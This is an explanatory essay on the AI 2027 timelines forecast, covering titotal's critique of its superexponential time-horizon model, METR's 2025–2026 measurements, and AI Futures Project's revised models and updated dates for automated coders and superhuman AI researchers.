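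Once RE-Bench is saturated, the model extends time horizons again, with new guesses for the starting horizon, the doubling time and the research speed-up. The median doubling time drops from 4.5 months to 3, partly because superexponential growth would have shortened it by then. But the forecasters also used the shorter time in the exponential and subexponential runs, so an "exponential" run speeds up until RE-Bench is saturated and then stops speeding up. AI Futures conceded this was a poor compromise but said it made little difference to the result. On Lifland's central estimates, the horizon must double about five times in this stage, so keeping 4.5 months would have added seven or eight months, before accounting for any research speed-up. That is small compared with the width of the forecast, but about as large as the interpolation error.

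This method also matched past data poorly when projected backward. According to titotal, the exponential version with Lifland's inputs looked as if AI progress would freeze for two years and then continue as before. AI Futures replied that the model's horizons are not directly comparable with METR's, because only the model's are measured against top experts. Adjusting for this difference would raise the curves by a factor of perhaps five. The superexponential curve would then fit recent points better but pre-2023 points worse, and the exponential would still fit poorly.

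titotal's main objection to the gaps, which make up the last stage, was that they are guesses about technology that does not exist yet, so nobody can check them. The forecasters did have some indirect evidence. Jurkovic, for instance, looked at how far AI's performance on METR's messier tasks lagged behind its performance on the tidier ones, and found delays of 7 and 15 months. But the final numbers depend heavily on who is guessing. Adding up the central estimates for all the gaps after the horizon stage gives about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch.

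titotal also found an inconsistency in one of them. For the gap to larger bodies of code, Lifland assumed that horizons would be doubling every three months, although in a superexponential run they would be doubling faster by that stage. titotal put the figure at 1.2 months after eight further doublings. The central estimates imply only about five, which gives 1.8 months, so the mismatch is smaller than titotal thought. AI Futures said that the criticism might be right.

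titotal's main question was why the model started from a guessed future date when METR's measurements allowed it to start from the present. AI Futures conceded the point, basically agreeing that the RE-Bench stage had no purpose. The stage was left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon report, and the team had been short of time. The replacement model has no RE-Bench stage and combines the separate gaps into a single optional one.

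### Whether a "least bad" model deserves weight

titotal's conclusion concerned the use of such models more than their construction. Toy models are harmless as an intellectual exercise, titotal wrote, but people should not base life decisions on them without the kind of support that physicists expect of a model. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, because it would also be shaky and would encourage overconfidence. The advice was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

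Lifland's defence is that people cannot avoid acting on some view of the future. Law school, for example, takes a large investment now for benefits spread over a career. Someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go is assuming that it is far away, while avoiding every such commitment assumes that it may be near. Lifland would rather state a probability, say 10% that AGI arrives before graduation, and see whether the degree is still worthwhile. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and publishing the model lets others find its flaws. He agrees with the advice to plan for extreme uncertainty but finds it hard to apply without numbers. Spreading AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years and giving some weight to AI companies' own short timelines are both forms of extreme uncertainty, but they call for very different plans.

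That answers the demand for physics-like validation, which no forecast of AGI could meet, but it does not establish that this model was good enough. As Mowshowitz put it, being the least bad is not sufficient, because a model must reach some minimum quality to be useful at all, though he thought this one did.

A model can also do harm if readers trust it more than its authors do. The April write-up had no prominent warning that many of its inputs were guesses. In the June discussion Lifland was reluctant to add one. He feared that people outside the rationalist movement centred on LessWrong would be too quick to dismiss the work as useless, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December AI Futures added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

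Lifland's own median of 2030 was later than either method's, partly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the replacement, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028, and he again set his own forecast later than the new model's. His intuition had moved his forecast in the right direction, which is some support for using intuition and the model together. The April write-up listed his adjusted median in the same table as the model's, so readers could see both.

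## Later METR data and the revised models

In spring 2025, as METR measured new AI models, members of AI Futures plotted the results on a graph of time horizons and presented the match with the graph's curve as support for their prediction. The match could not support the timelines model, because that model had not produced the curve. The curve was also much steeper than the model's. With the median inputs, the model's superexponential formula gives an 80% horizon of 65 minutes at the end of 2025, while the graph showed about four hours.

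This gap affected how people read the evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, tdo (2025) posted METR's estimate of its 80% horizon, 25 minutes, in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*. A reader compared this with the four hours on the graph and called it strong evidence against the superexponential model. The estimate was strong evidence against the graph, but the model's own curve was at only 29 minutes in early August.

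AI Futures Project apologised for the graph in December and claimed that the graph had understated the case for the forecast. The claim has some basis, because the graph predicted better performance from new AI systems than the timelines model did. By the end of the year, however, the new systems had fallen short of both predictions.

### titotal's second comment and the 2025 data

titotal's comment of January 2026 rested on METR's exponential having held up better than AI 2027's superexponential. The table compares three curves with METR's measurements. Each curve starts from 15 minutes on 1 April 2025 and leaves out any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

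| Date | Exponential, 7-month doublings | Exponential, 4.5-month doublings | Superexponential | Longest measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 23 min | 29 min | 29 min | 25 min (GPT-5) |
| 19 November 2025 | 32 min | 48 min | 51 min | 32 min (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |
| Mid-November 2026 | 1.7 hours | 5 hours | 10.5 hours | roughly 2.5–7 hours, converted from a 50% horizon |

The November 2025 figure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running estimates, fell exactly on the seven-month trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a few days later, did no better, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. So titotal was right that METR's trend had been more accurate on the measure AI 2027 used.

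The 2025 data show that the model's pace was too fast, not that its curve had the wrong shape. The superexponential and the 4.5-month exponential have the same first doubling by construction, and in November they were still only three minutes apart, so no measurement could have distinguished them by then. A seven-month doubling was also within the forecasters' 80% interval, so the result counted against their median but did not refute the model.

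AI Futures calculated a more favourable figure for the first part of this period, when the 80% horizon went from 15 minutes on 1 April to 26 minutes with GPT-5 on 7 August. It took the interval to be 3.2 months, which would mean a doubling about every four months. The interval is actually 4.2 months, so the doubling time was about 5.3 months. Counting from late February, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was nearly seven months.

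Growth in the 50% horizon still fit an exponential, but it was faster than METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about five hours for Opus 4.5. That is a doubling roughly every four months, whereas METR's trend would have reached only about 2.4 hours. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated in August that the horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

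### A faster exponential or a superexponential?

By early 2026 the best models were reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

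METR then added much longer tasks. With these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours.

AI 2027's curves show 80% horizons, which are shorter than 50% horizons. The ratio between the two was about four to one across METR's earlier models, 5.5 to one for GPT-5 and nearly 11 to one for Opus 4.5. Dividing a 50% horizon of 27 hours by these ratios gives an 80% horizon of between 2.5 and 7 hours. This range is above the seven-month trend and close to the 4.5-month exponential, but below the 10.5 hours on the superexponential curve.

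The comparison is too rough to rule out the superexponential. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, more than the gap between the two fast curves. Part of this error would cancel out because it would also affect the 15-minute starting point, but METR has changed its tasks since measuring that starting point.

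Doubling times are more reliable. They changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, although one bias it could not test, stronger testers on harder tasks, might change them more. But the 3.6-month figure does not show whether growth is superexponential either. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months takes the horizon from 15 minutes in April 2025 to 10.5 hours in mid-November 2026, and the superexponential curve reaches the same point by starting slower and speeding up. The two diverge after that, because a doubling on the superexponential curve takes about 2.6 months if it starts in November 2026 and 1.8 months if it starts in July 2027. If doublings still take 3.6 months in the middle of 2027, the April 2025 superexponential curve is wrong.

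Estimates of the doubling time have fallen from about 210 days to 185, 135 and now about 110. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AIs. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend can steepen while models cross that range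 even if their underlying progress is steady. This effect cannot explain the rapid growth of 2026, when 50% horizons were well past 30 minutes.

The faster growth may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the change to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successes. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing power. Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

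METR still prefers an exponential, which it found fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola, like AI 2027's curve, becomes infinite at a finite date. But METR's comparison used models released up to March 2025, before the period in question.

These horizons also don't cover all of the work that AI Futures is trying to forecast. METR's November study included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

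Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a harsher conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for research work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compared these with a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. METR did not measure that horizon; Naam derived it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With the 2.5 to 7 hours estimated above, the gap at OpenAI shrinks to a factor of 12 to 35, which still leaves it very uncertain what horizon would suffice for a superhuman coder (SC).

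### The December 2025 model

AI Futures began revising its model before most of these data existed. The May 2025 version tended to delay superexponential growth but kept the overall design.

The December 2025 model replaced the earlier design. It projects effective compute from the growth of computing power, human labour and AI assistance, and allows for slower future growth in chip production, investment and hiring. It then uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach an automated coder (AC), the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

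The model then tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. When AI matches the best human researcher in this too, it counts as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do AI research without people. The last stage covers these AIs improving themselves. In some simulations they reach superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power is available.

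With Lifland's parameters, the model's median for an AC was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to 2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data, and put 80% of his probability between mid-2027 and 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

An AC is a slightly weaker milestone than an SC, so these dates understate how far the forecast moved. The old model put an SC in 2027 to 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the change to a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and says that improved modelling changed the group's views more than new data did. This supports titotal's complaint about the model's structure, because a change in how the model represented one process moved the result by several years.

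The new model addresses the complaint about superexponential growth less well. It keeps the same type of curve, with a median d of 0.92 instead of 0.9. According to a calculation in the forum question that prompted titotal's January comment, setting d to 1, so that horizons grow exponentially with effective compute, delays the AC until 2042, about eleven years after Lifland's late-2030 median. AI Futures lets visitors to its website change d, which makes the assumption easy to see but does not validate it.

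### Grading AI 2027 against events

In early 2026, AI Futures compared each of the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and calculated that events overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI Futures moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

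This comparison uses data that the forecasters did not have when they wrote, so it is closer to what titotal wanted than a backcast would be. But the percentage depends on how the predictions are combined. AI Futures averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The exercise also evaluates the scenario rather than the December model, which titotal was asking about.

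### The 2026 updates

The forecasts shifted to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. The table gives the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted after using their judgement to adjust the models' results.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
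| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change largely to METR's new results. Both forecasters had assumed a present doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The shorter doubling time responds to new data, as titotal had asked, but the lower threshold is another judgement that nobody can check yet.

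In August, AI Futures stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". They said nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed so strongly about superexponential growth that their predictions could differ vastly. titotal had made much the same criticism a year earlier.

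The update added two other ways of estimating when an AC would arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers. AI Futures gave coding uplift the most weight. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an AC would arrive in spring 2028.

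This makes the forecast depend much less on superexponential growth, but coding uplift is harder to measure than time horizons. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04, from a METR study, while Anthropic's employees had estimated an uplift of 4 for their own work. With his other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

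All three methods produced similar dates, which AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The update also raised the estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's incorrect predictions was that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

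The largest revision, on 10 November, drew mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters now expected an SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

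Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November under 4%. This directly tested one of the new model's central quantities, and the model did badly, though because its forecast was too slow. The result lends some support to titotal's view that such models are fragile, but somewhat weakens the idea that they exaggerate the pace of progress. The test was not conclusive, however. At the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

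AI Futures updated the forecast by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for an SAR. These simulations were so unlikely under the model that they are a doubtful basis for predicting what happens next, and AI Futures had not established why the model was wrong. AI Futures also used several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

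In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepted METR's report as evidence about the automation of AI research, but not about what would follow. People who expect AI to take longer often think progress in other fields will depend on data that is slow to collect, and faster AI research at Anthropic does not show otherwise. He also thought more computing power for experiments probably explained part of the acceleration.

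METR's estimate also makes it harder to test titotal's claim about superexponential growth, which AI Futures expects even without AI's help with research. If that help made progress 1.7 times faster across the industry, a doubling that now takes 3.6 months would take about six months without it, longer than the 4.5 months AI Futures assumed at the start. This is only an illustration, because the 1.7 figure applies to one company at one time. But AI's help could steepen the trend in METR's graph, so a steepening trend would not by itself show that d is below 1. A proper test would plot horizons against effective compute, which people outside the AI companies can only estimate.
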